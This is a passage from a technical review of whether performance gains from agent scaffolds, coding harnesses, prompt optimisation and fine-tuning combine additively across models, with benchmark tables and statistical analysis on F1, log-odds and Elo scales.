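
- planning, which tells the model to break the task into sub-goals
- tool use, which describes the search commands
- memory, which tells it to keep a record of what it has found
- structured reasoning, which sets out a format for each step of an argument
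- reflection, which asks it to judge its progress after each step

The main test used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 using F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

Tool use alone scored higher than the full set of five parts, averaging 0.233 over ten random seeds compared with 0.177 (p = 0.023). Liu also fitted an additive formula to the 32 scores, with one fixed effect for each part, and it explained 92% of their variance. Yet the effects of many parts changed sign depending on which other parts were present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection.

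Effects can add up this well and still change sign because one part, tool use, has a much larger effect than the others. Scaffolds with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. In Liu's full list of scores, this difference accounts for about 86% of the variance. The average effects of the other four parts account for another 6%, which leaves 8% for all interactions and noise.

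Among the 16 scaffolds that include tools, adding up the average effects of the other four parts explains only about 37% of the variance. That figure is the relevant one for a developer who has already decided to include tools. The 92% figure mostly reflects that models do better with tools than without them. That difference is partly artificial, because the text describing the tools also contained the command for submitting an answer.

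### How much of the interaction is noise

The 32 scores came from a single seed. Liu ran 16 of the combinations with ten seeds, and the published averages make most of the sign changes look like luck. Memory is the clearest case:

| Memory added to | Change in F1, one seed | Change in F1, average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| tool use | −0.104 | −0.006 |
| tool use, reflection | −0.008 | 0.000 |
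| tool use, planning, structured reasoning | +0.063 | 0.000 |
| tool use, planning, structured reasoning, reflection | −0.044 | +0.007 |

With one seed, memory seems to help or hurt depending on which other scaffold parts it is combined with, but over ten seeds it has no effect in any combination. The large benefit of structured reasoning in the earlier example is similarly unreliable, because it depends on a score of 0.254 for a scaffold that averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds.

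Noise in the baseline is especially harmful because every separate gain or loss is measured from it. With the single seed, tool use alone scored 0.284, and adding each of the other parts lowered the score by between 0.067 and 0.104. Subtracting all four losses gives the full scaffold a predicted score of −0.039, which is impossible, and its actual score was 0.210. With the ten-seed averages, the four losses sum to 0.075, the predicted score is 0.158 and the actual score is 0.177. The apparent interaction, which is the gap between the predicted and actual scores, therefore falls from 0.249 to 0.019.

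The forecast equals the sum of the four scores with one part added each, minus three times the baseline, so any random error in the baseline is tripled. Scores for the same scaffold varied between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 0.04. If the errors are independent, the gap between forecast and result has a standard deviation of about 0.15, more than half of the average score with tools. Studies that sum several gains from one baseline should therefore measure that baseline more often than anything else.

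One interaction, between reflection and structured reasoning, may be real. In the ten-seed averages, reflection lowered the score by 0.040 when Liu added it to tool use alone, and by 0.034 when memory was also present. In the three pairs of scaffolds that also had structured reasoning, adding reflection changed the score by no more than 0.011 in either direction.

Liu also reports, as a sign of interaction, how often a part helped more, or hurt less, in a larger scaffold than in a smaller one contained in it. This happened in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%, with an interval from 43% to 66%. That interval includes the roughly 50% expected if effects were exactly additive and the scores were noisy.

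Liu also found that, in all six pairings of a model with a benchmark, at least one smaller scaffold matched or beat the full one. With several smaller scaffolds to compare, this could happen by chance. The ten-seed comparison on HotpotQA is better evidence that extra parts can hurt. Tool use alone still scored higher when Liu left out the seed that had suggested the comparison (p = 0.046).

### A possible crossover with model size

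Reflection seems to change from harmful to helpful as the model grows. When Liu added it to tool use, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.284 to 0.212, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.369 to 0.441. If both changes are real, this is a crossover, which rescaling the scores can't remove.

The evidence for the smaller model is fairly good, since the loss was still 0.040 over ten seeds (p = 0.008). Liu ran the larger model with only one seed and with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Reflection raised its score in seven of the eight scaffolds with tools, but by only 0.023 on average. If the larger model's scores vary between seeds as much as the smaller one's, chance could easily produce a rise of that size.

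The larger model's gains also failed to add up. Each of the four other parts raised its score when Liu added them separately to tool use alone, and these gains sum to 0.167. Adding all four together raised the score by 0.003. The same warning about the baseline applies, because the shortfall of 0.164 is only about one standard deviation if the noise is similar.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 in the combinations that Liu tried, so there were almost no effects to add. None of the models was near the frontier, and each had at most four steps per question, which gives planning and memory little chance to help.

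The HotpotQA results don't convert into Elo points either, because F1 gives partial credit and so isn't a chance of success. Liu's other benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems and scores each answer as right or wrong. On GSM8K, adding planning to the other four parts cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42% to 24%, a loss of about 144 Elo points. This test again used only one seed and 100 questions.

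### Three scaffolds and five models, tested in log-odds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested additivity on the scale that Elo uses. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, which often require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of five models with three scaffolds:

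- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles, and the rater can send the work back
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

The statistical test compares two formulas. In the simpler one, each scaffold adds a fixed amount to every model's log-odds:

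log-odds of success = question + level + model + scaffold

The fuller formula lets the scaffold's contribution differ from model to model. If scaffold gains were additive on this scale, the fuller formula would fit only slightly better than the additive one, and the χ² statistic for the improvement (8 degrees of freedom) would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time.

It was far higher in all three versions of the data. It was 82.95 when attempts that ended in a technical error counted as failures, 122.18 when attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models were left out, and 81.38 when only questions that every pairing completed at least once were kept. The test treats a pairing's three attempts at a question as separate evidence, which probably overstates its certainty. But even if the three attempts were worth no more than one, the lowest value would still be about 27.

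The size of the gain from changing scaffolds also differs greatly between models. On the harder level, excluding the faulty attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gain of about 246 Elo points. The same change gained GPT-5.5 only about 15 Elo points, and its best and worst scaffolds were about 6 percentage points, or 62 Elo points, apart. An evaluator who measured the change on GPT-5.5 and added the same 15 Elo points to Opus's ReAct score would have predicted 58% for Opus with planner-actor-rater.

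Part of Opus's gain may come from Starace's decision to leave out the runs that hit errors. The errors arose in runs where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation, which presumably happens more on long, difficult questions, so the remaining runs may have been easier. If the excluded runs count as failures, Opus reaches 70% instead of 84%, and its gain falls to about 105 Elo points. The true gain probably lies between the two estimates, both of which are much larger than GPT-5.5's gain.

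ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser that keeps its place between actions, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore can't separate the effect of the scaffold's structure from the effect of its tools.

Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Here are their results on the harder level, with errors counted as failures:

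| Model | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 22.5% | −20.2 (−28.7 to −11.6) | −163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 59.7% | −2.3 (−9.7 to +4.7) | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 65.5% | −4.3 (−10.5 to +1.6) | −34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% | +4.3 (−0.8 to +8.9) | +47 |
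| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | +10.9 (+3.5 to +18.6) | +123 |

The change hurts Haiku and helps Gemini, and both intervals exclude zero. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that the same scaffold change can help one model and hurt another. Haiku's loss is well supported, since it also lost 23 points on the easier level. Gemini's gain is less certain, because it is one of ten such comparisons across the two levels and was only about one point on the easier level.

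Starace predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty attempts excluded, this held on the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus may have had little room to improve on the easy questions, or a poor scaffold may hold a strong model back more on hard ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

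All five models ran with their reasoning mode switched off to limit costs. Scaffolds that make a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so their gains could be smaller when reasoning is on, as it normally is. A newer test suggests that the effect of reasoning also depends on the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026; a different Liu from the five-part experiment) tested one open model on 45 coding tasks with reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning off lowered the model's score by 11 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but raised it by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, two full coding products. These changes amount to only one to five solved tasks.

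### Coding harnesses and repeated runs

Most commercial engineering on scaffolds goes into coding harnesses, and developers often credit a new harness with a gain of a few points. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across the harnesses.

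The experiment that Vats and Golev presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference is too small to settle whether gains from the harness and the model add up. The Goose harness trailed OpenCode by 2 points with one model and by 8 with the other. The 6-point difference is the estimated interaction, and the published intervals imply a margin of error of about ±13 points.

The harness had a much clearer effect on token use. OpenCode used 41 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task as Goose with one model, and 42 times as many with the other. Switching from Goose to OpenCode therefore had almost exactly the same effect on both models when token use per solved task is measured on a logarithmic scale.

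Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode) on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same combination typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Most of the individual changes that seem to come from the harness are therefore no more than variation between identical runs.

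They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, enough to measure smaller differences. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the entire 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 percentage points of zero. OpenCode scored 9 points below mini-SWE-agent with the open model Qwen3.8-27B (about 85 Elo points), but about 2 points above it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (about 22 Elo points). A test rejected the hypothesis that the difference between these harnesses was the same for all four models (p < 0.001).

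The evidence for an interaction between model and harness is stronger than the evidence for a change of sign, because DeepSeek's 2-point gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek gained much more on the 45 hardest tasks, solving 27 in each of two runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. That lead is worth about 101 Elo points. Even for a single model, a harness's gain on one set of tasks may not predict its gain on another well.

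The harnesses' limits on the length of a single response may explain Qwen's loss. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended this way, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could still explain the increase (p = 0.076). If the response limit is the cause, a small fix would remove much of the interaction between model and harness, and estimates of that interaction may become outdated with the harness's next release.

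Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, did about equally well in every harness. It solved 36 or 37 of the hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's 2-percentage-point lead here is close to its 1.6-point lead with DeepSeek, but because Opus's scores are nearer 100%, it equals about 63 Elo points, compared with about 19 for DeepSeek. Whether the two models benefit equally from Claude Code therefore depends on the scale, and the data are too noisy to support a firm conclusion on either scale.

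The stable cost ratio that Vats and Golev found did not hold for these models. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

### Parts that do the same job

A factorial experiment with four conditions can show whether two parts fix the same failures. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants in simulated workplaces, tried a set of skills and an overall guiding prompt, each present or absent. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one harness, the skills alone added 22 percentage points and the prompt alone added 26. Together they added 39, less than the sum of 48, but the shortfall could be due to chance (p = 0.378).

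The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47 points from the skills and 54 from the prompt, but only 50 from both (p = 0.001 for the interaction). Adding percentage points would predict a gain of 101, which is impossible. Adding log-odds also predicts too large a gain. If the model started at 3%, it would predict a score of about 98% with both parts, while the actual score would be 53%. The skills added 47 points without the prompt but nothing with it, so no order-preserving scale makes the two gains additive.

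*ClawsBench* attributes this to a ceiling in task difficulty. Either part alone raises the stronger models' scores from near zero to about 55–60%, and the remaining tasks may be too hard for them with any scaffold of this kind. For two pairings of model and harness, the skills also made unsafe actions more common, and the prompt offset much of the increase. An evaluator who tested only the skills would have overestimated the full system's risk.

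Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a similar pattern from removing parts, but the evidence is weaker. The scaffold led an agent through the steps of the scientific method as it wrote programs to find patterns in DNA. With the full scaffold, the agent's best programs averaged 0.803. The average rose to 0.848 without the numerical predictions, 0.861 without the agent's notes on causes, and 0.857 without the comparison of predictions with results, each removed on its own. If these gains added up, removing all three parts would raise the average by 0.157, to 0.960. Removing the whole scaffold gave 0.861.

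The apparent interaction is large but uncertain, again because of the baseline. Each version had ten runs, and the full scaffold's scores varied more than any other's. The shortfall of 0.099 therefore has a standard error of about 0.06. Smith calculates that some of the smaller differences between versions would need 27 to 45 runs each to detect reliably. The experiment also didn't test versions with two parts removed, so more runs alone wouldn't show which parts overlap.

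A scaffold may also change the test along with the system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six frontier models in four configurations on safety benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, the study had 62,808 results, and scaffolds had little effect on measured safety once the question format was fixed. A scaffold that splits a question into separate model calls can lose the multiple-choice options, which changes the score even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Gringras recommends testing each model with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with and without the scaffold.

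### Designs, scales and verdicts

| Experiment | Design | Scale | Do the gains add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | all 32 combinations of five parts, 100 questions; ten seeds for 16 combinations on one small model | F1 | roughly, for the small model over ten seeds; possible crossover with model size |
| Starace | three scaffolds × five models, 139 questions, three attempts planned | log-odds | no; scaffold gains differ by model, with a probable crossover between scaffolds with identical tools |
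| Liu and Han | three harnesses × seven models on 45 tasks, four of the models on 445 more, with reruns | percentage points | most harness effects are small, but at least one depends clearly on the model |
| Vats and Golev | three harnesses × two models, 50 tasks | percentage points | too few tasks to tell |
| *ClawsBench* | two parts, each present or absent, on several models | percentage points | roughly for a weaker model; far less than additive for stronger ones |
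| Ho and colleagues | half of the 16 combinations of four parts, plus one more | similarity to a correct file | consistent with adding, but there was little gain to add |
| Smith | parts removed one at a time, ten runs per version | benchmark score | apparently less than additive, but too noisy to be sure |
| Gringras | six models × four configurations | safety benchmark scores | scaffold effects are small once the question format is fixed |

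## Fine-tuning combined with prompts, tools and scaffolds

The experiments on scaffolds mostly used models as their developers had released them. Fine-tuning a model may change how much a scaffold helps. It may teach the model to do unaided what the scaffold was making it do, so that the scaffold adds little, or it may teach the model to use the scaffold well, so that the scaffold adds more.

### The compute-equivalent gain

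Davidson and colleagues compare fine-tuning with prompts, tools and scaffolds by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. Expecting these gains to multiply is the same as expecting improvements to add on the scale of the logarithm of training computation. How this scale relates to others depends on the curve that links training computation to performance. If every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of log-odds, the gains multiply if and only if improvements add in log-odds. The same holds for percentage points if every tenfold increase adds the same number of them. Researchers can draw the curve from unimproved models before anyone tests a combination, so they can use this scale to make a prediction that could prove wrong, which they couldn't do with a scale constructed to fit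 the result.

Most of the problems also come from that curve. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, they report a more than 67-fold gain from cleaned scientific text because a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary model with 540 billion on two hard mathematics benchmarks. The larger model took about 67 times as much computation to train, and there was no even larger model to show how far the gain exceeded 67.

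Adding a majority vote raised the lower bound from 67 to 2,000. The ratio of these two lower bounds, about 30, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the vote's own contribution. If fine-tuning alone contributed a factor of 1,700 and the total was only just above 2,000, the vote contributed a factor of about 1.2.

Davidson and colleagues also fitted a curve to get point estimates for four benchmarks. The last column divides one estimate by the other:

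| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority vote | Factor added by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

They considered some of these estimates implausibly high, which suggests that the fitted curve doesn't describe how performance grows. A gain can also be high simply because extra training does little to raise scores on a benchmark. They dismissed as meaningless a gain of 0.05 for step-by-step reasoning on one dataset, which arose because the larger of two models happened to do worse there than the smaller. The gain can't be calculated for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of training would let a model without a scaffold browse the web or run code.

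Some of the combined figures are already based on the assumption that gains multiply. InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900-fold is the product of the gains from two steps. Training on human demonstrations helped more than a 30-fold increase in computation, and training on human preferences then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the two gains assumes that the demonstrations would help a model trained with 130 times the computation just as much.

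Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain on a single task is usually much lower than the product of the individual gains, partly because multiplying several gains quickly produces enormous numbers. They didn't have the data to check. Eli and Joel, two forecasters working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the analysis into a trend over time. They also found the data insufficient, and they made experiments on how well improvements combine a high priority. They were concerned about models whose weights become public or are stolen, since other people can then keep adding improvements.

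### METR's steps from 5% to 38%

In March 2024 METR reported an experiment that measured several improvements in turn. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. METR started with the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant), and ended with the best scaffold it had built:

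| System | Success rate | Gain in log-odds | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% | – | – |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% | 2.10 | 364 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, best scaffold | 38% | 0.36 | 62 |

The first step is about three times as large as the second in percentage points. In log-odds it is about six times as large, because it starts near zero. Its size is also uncertain, since the 5% has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which alone puts the step anywhere from about 300 to 460 Elo points. METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model, so the true gain from post-training is probably smaller. The second step was not statistically significant.

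METR concluded tentatively that it isn't easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once competent fine-tuning has prepared it for work as an agent. That may be right, but the small second step doesn't show that post-training had used up the scaffold's potential. The scaffold might have been worth just as little to the raw model. To find out, METR would have needed a fourth measurement, of the raw model in the best scaffold. Here is what three possible results would have meant:

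| Raw GPT-4 in the best scaffold | Scaffold's gain for the raw model | Scaffold's gain after post-training | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 62 | the scaffold works only with the training |
| 7% | about 62 | 62 | additive in log-odds |
| 15% | 210 | 62 | the training replaces most of the scaffold |

All three are consistent with the published results. In the last case, if METR had added the scaffold first, it would have reported nearly equal gains of 210 points for the scaffold and 216 for post-training.

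The raw model may have gained little from the later scaffolds, because they used OpenAI's chat format and function-calling method, which a raw model has presumably never learned. The step labelled "scaffold" was also partly a training step, because the best scaffold used a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among eight proposed actions each time it acted.

METR ran the same scaffolds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which allows a partial cross-check. In the best scaffold, GPT-3.5 trailed GPT-4 by roughly the amount that post-training had added, which puts its score at about 13%. If the scaffold also added 62 Elo points to GPT-3.5, its score without the scaffold would have been between 9% and 10%. With so few tasks, a rise of 3 or 4 percentage points can't be distinguished from no gain or from a gain twice as large. METR had also developed the scaffolds for GPT-4, so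 even a clear difference might only show that they suited GPT-4 better. And since both models had been through post-training, the comparison provides no direct evidence about the missing measurement.

### Optimising prompts and weights together

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, took all four measurements. They improved each of three small models in two ways. Prompt optimisation searched the model's own successful runs for worked examples that raised its score when included in the prompt. Fine-tuning trained the model on its own successful runs.

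The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-step questions and GSM8K's school mathematics. "Both" means fine-tuning first and then optimising prompts for the fine-tuned model. The last column is the forecast from adding the two separate gains in log-odds:

| Model and benchmark | Neither | Prompts only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17.2% | 33.8% | 22.9% | 33.0% | 42.2% |
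| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 13.2% | 33.3% | 12.2% | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 31.6% | 46.9% | 34.8% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 46.4% | 40.7% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 24.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 26.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 72.7% | 77.9% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

On GSM8K, the forecasts are within 1.5 percentage points of the results, but there was little gain to add up. On HotpotQA, Mistral and Llama 3 fell 9 and 7 points short of their forecasts. These are the two cases in which fine-tuning alone clearly helped, and in both the combination scored no better than optimised prompts alone. For Llama 3, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3 points with plain prompts and lowered it by 3 with optimised ones. This reversal may not be real, because each figure averages only three runs on 1,500 questions.

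The paper's full title says that the two methods "work better together", which is true in a weaker sense than additivity: a combination can beat each method alone and still gain much less than the sum of their separate gains. In seven of nine pairings of model and task, the best score came from a sequence that used both methods. Three of the pairings used a flower-classification task with only 50 test examples, so one flower changes a score by 2 points.

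The order of the steps matters because better prompts lead to more successful runs, and so to more examples for fine-tuning. On the flower task, Llama 2 got nothing right with plain prompts, so it had no successful runs to learn from. Fine-tuning became possible once optimised prompts had raised its accuracy to 57%.

Soylu and colleagues also tried optimising prompts, fine-tuning, and then optimising prompts again. This sequence raised Mistral to 37.6% and Llama 3 to 46.7% on HotpotQA, still below the forecasts. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the optimised prompt in each training example with the plain one but kept the answer. The model therefore practised giving the answers that a good prompt would have produced, without seeing that prompt. This left the prompt less to add, which may help to explain the shortfall.

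*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes a more favourable relationship. It reports that prompts and fine-tuning worked "synergistically" in a chemistry model, and that the benefit of fine-tuning depended heavily on the quality of the prompt. This means the two interact, but the word "synergistically" is not enough to show whether their combined gain exceeded the sum of their separate gains on any particular scale.

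### Teaching a model to plan

Some scaffolds ask the model to write a plan before it changes any code. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested whether fine-tuning could replace this step. They took 576 successful runs of a different open model, GLM-4.7, which had planned and then fixed software problems inside Claude Code. They trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning parts only and another on both the planning and the execution. Each version then attempted 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, with and without writing its own plan first:

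| Model | No plan | Own plan | Planning step's gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.8% | 48.2% | +38 |
| Trained on plans only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −4 |
| Trained on plans and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% | +21 |

Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish between learning planning habits and learning to follow a written plan. The model trained only on plans had learned habits such as when to stop exploring and start editing, and it applied them without being asked to plan. But its training included no examples of a written plan being carried out, so writing one didn't help. The other model learned both.

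The results fit this account, but they also show absorption in the second model. Its planning step added 21 Elo points, compared with 38 for the original, so the combined gains are less than additive for both trained models. The results fall below what adding log-odds predicts by about 6 percentage points for the model trained on plans and 2 for the one trained on plans and execution. With 500 problems, the 6-point shortfall is suggestive, but the 2-point shortfall could easily be chance.

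It is also unclear what the training taught. No comparison model was trained on runs without plans, so some of the 10-point gain could come from GLM-4.7's coding skill or from practice with Claude Code's tools rather than from planning.

A stronger model can also supply a better plan. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans and the original Qwen model carried them out, the success rate was 57.8%. The trained model nearly matched that with its own plans. The experiment didn't combine the training with Sonnet's plans, which would have been a more demanding test of whether the two gains overlap. Adding the gains in log-odds predicts a 67% success rate for that combination. If training and outside plans fix the same failures, the rate would stay near 58%.

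Without a planning step, the same training added 70 Elo points in Claude Code but only 11 in OpenCode and 28 in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues say that training increased the benefit of planning. It did in the two unfamiliar scaffolds, from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in OpenCode and from 1.8 to 3.2 in mini-SWE-agent, though these increases amount to two and seven problems out of 500. In Claude Code, the benefit fell from 5.4 points to 3.0.

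### Models trained in one scaffold and used in another

Most public training data for coding agents comes from a single open-source scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues ran four fine-tuned models, and the original models behind them, in OpenHands and three other scaffolds. Here is what fine-tuning was worth in each scaffold, calculated from their success rates:

| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
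|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | +174 | +167 | −156 | +336 |
| SERA | +185 | +88 | +157 | +246 |
| Nex-N1 | +159 | +214 | +79 | +131 |
| Nebius | +187 | +147 | +66 | +79 |

(All figures are Elo points. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from their developers and not from the same series of runs, so comparisons with that column are less certain.)

In every row, the gain from fine-tuning varies widely between scaffolds, so a single number for it would be badly wrong for at least one of them. The clearest case is SWE-Lego, which its developers trained in OpenHands. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 29% to 53% there but lowered it from 18% to 8% in OpenCode. With 500 problems, this crossover is far too large to be chance. It happened because SWE-Lego writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read, so most attempts contained no usable action. A small program to translate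 the calls might remove much of the interaction.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models become tied to the scaffold they were trained in, because their scores vary more between scaffolds than the original models' scores do. But a lower score in another scaffold doesn't by itself show that training contributed less there. SWE-Lego scores 53% in OpenHands and 38% in mini-SWE-agent, which it wasn't trained in, while the original model scores 29% and 8%. Fine-tuning therefore added more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, whether measured in percentage points (30 compared with 24) or Elo points.

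Whether the trained model has the wider spread across scaffolds also depends on the scale. SERA's success rates span 28 percentage points across the four scaffolds, and the original model's span 21. In log-odds, the original model has the wider span, at 269 Elo points to SERA's 207. For SWE-Lego, Nex-N1 and Nebius, the trained model has the wider spread on both scales, so the general conclusion that training widens the spread probably holds. Training on several formats doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this, since Nex-N1 was trained that way and its gains still range from 79 to 214 Elo points.

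An even sharper reversal appears when the alternative is no scaffold at all. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, asked models to write a missing piece of code for the web framework Django. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on runs of the scaffold SWE-agent:

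| Model | No scaffold | SWE-agent, at most ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, original | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 66.6% | 39.6% |

The smaller model needs fine-tuning to do well with the scaffold, but fine-tuning makes it much worse when it works without one. In that case, the fine-tuned model solved 169 fewer of the 359 tasks than the original, again mostly because of formatting. Shibaev and colleagues found 113 tasks that the original model had solved but where the fine-tuned one wrapped its code in tags that the test program couldn't read, and another 54 where it introduced indentation errors.

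The larger model kept its ability to answer in the plain format, so there is no crossover, but the gains still don't add up. Fine-tuning added about 338 Elo points in the scaffold and 19 without it. The ten-step limit explains part of this difference, because models in the scaffold had to open the file themselves, while models without it received the contents directly. When Shibaev and colleagues allowed 75 steps, the fine-tuned larger model reached 63.5%. They didn't test the original model with 75 steps, so we don't know how much of the 338-point gain came from greater skill and how much from learning to finish quickly.

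Fine-tuning can also combine well with resources it wasn't designed for. *MindForge* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on complete software projects and tested on building whole programs from descriptions. Training raised its score from 61.3% to 72.0% when the model also received the tests its program had to pass, and from 18.9% to 23.5% when it did not. If these scores are treated as success rates, the gains are 84 and 48 Elo points, so training and tests reinforce each other in log-odds. The relative gain, however, was larger without the tests, where training multiplied the score by 1.24, compared with 1.17 with them.

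Scaffold improvements can likewise carry over to other models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold while its model stays fixed, and reports that the changes still helped when quite different models ran the scaffold. This is evidence against extreme co-adaptation, in which a scaffold suits only the model it was developed with. For the gains to be additive, they would also have to be the same size across models.

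Absorption might also be visible across the industry. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that more complex scaffolds now bring diminishing gains and that a model's own expertise largely determines performance. We would expect this if developers train new models on runs from good scaffolds. But gains would also level off if elaborate scaffolds had reached the limit of what they can do for any model, whether or not it was trained on such runs.

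### Elicitation gaps

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a trained model can do, through prompting, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding or more computation at run time. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's measured performance and the performance it would reach with better elicitation.

A better scaffold can raise scores substantially even without any training. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%, a gap of about 210 Elo points. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, a gap of about 300 points.

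This widening doesn't show that stronger models gain more from elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each elicitation level, so the gap was free to vary, and the high-elicitation results came from a different scaffold for almost every model. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the forecasts were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation, a gap of only about 80 rating points. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to people having spent much less effort on Cybench. An elicitation gap measured this way therefore depends on how much effort people have made as well as on the model.

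*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways to improve an agent built on an open model, using a fixed budget of 8 GPU-hours, worth less than $36: more attempts, more steps per attempt, revised prompts, training on the agent's own successes, and a revised scaffold. The agent started with a 58% success rate on a set of security exercises, and the best improvement raised that by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The study mostly compared the improvements separately, so the five gains can't be added to estimate what an attacker with a larger budget would achieve.

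Wei and colleagues did measure an interaction between fine-tuning and repeated attempts. They found that training the agent on its own successes made its attempts less varied, especially after longer training. On the exercises that supplied the training runs, the agent trained longest did better on a first attempt but worse when it had many attempts.

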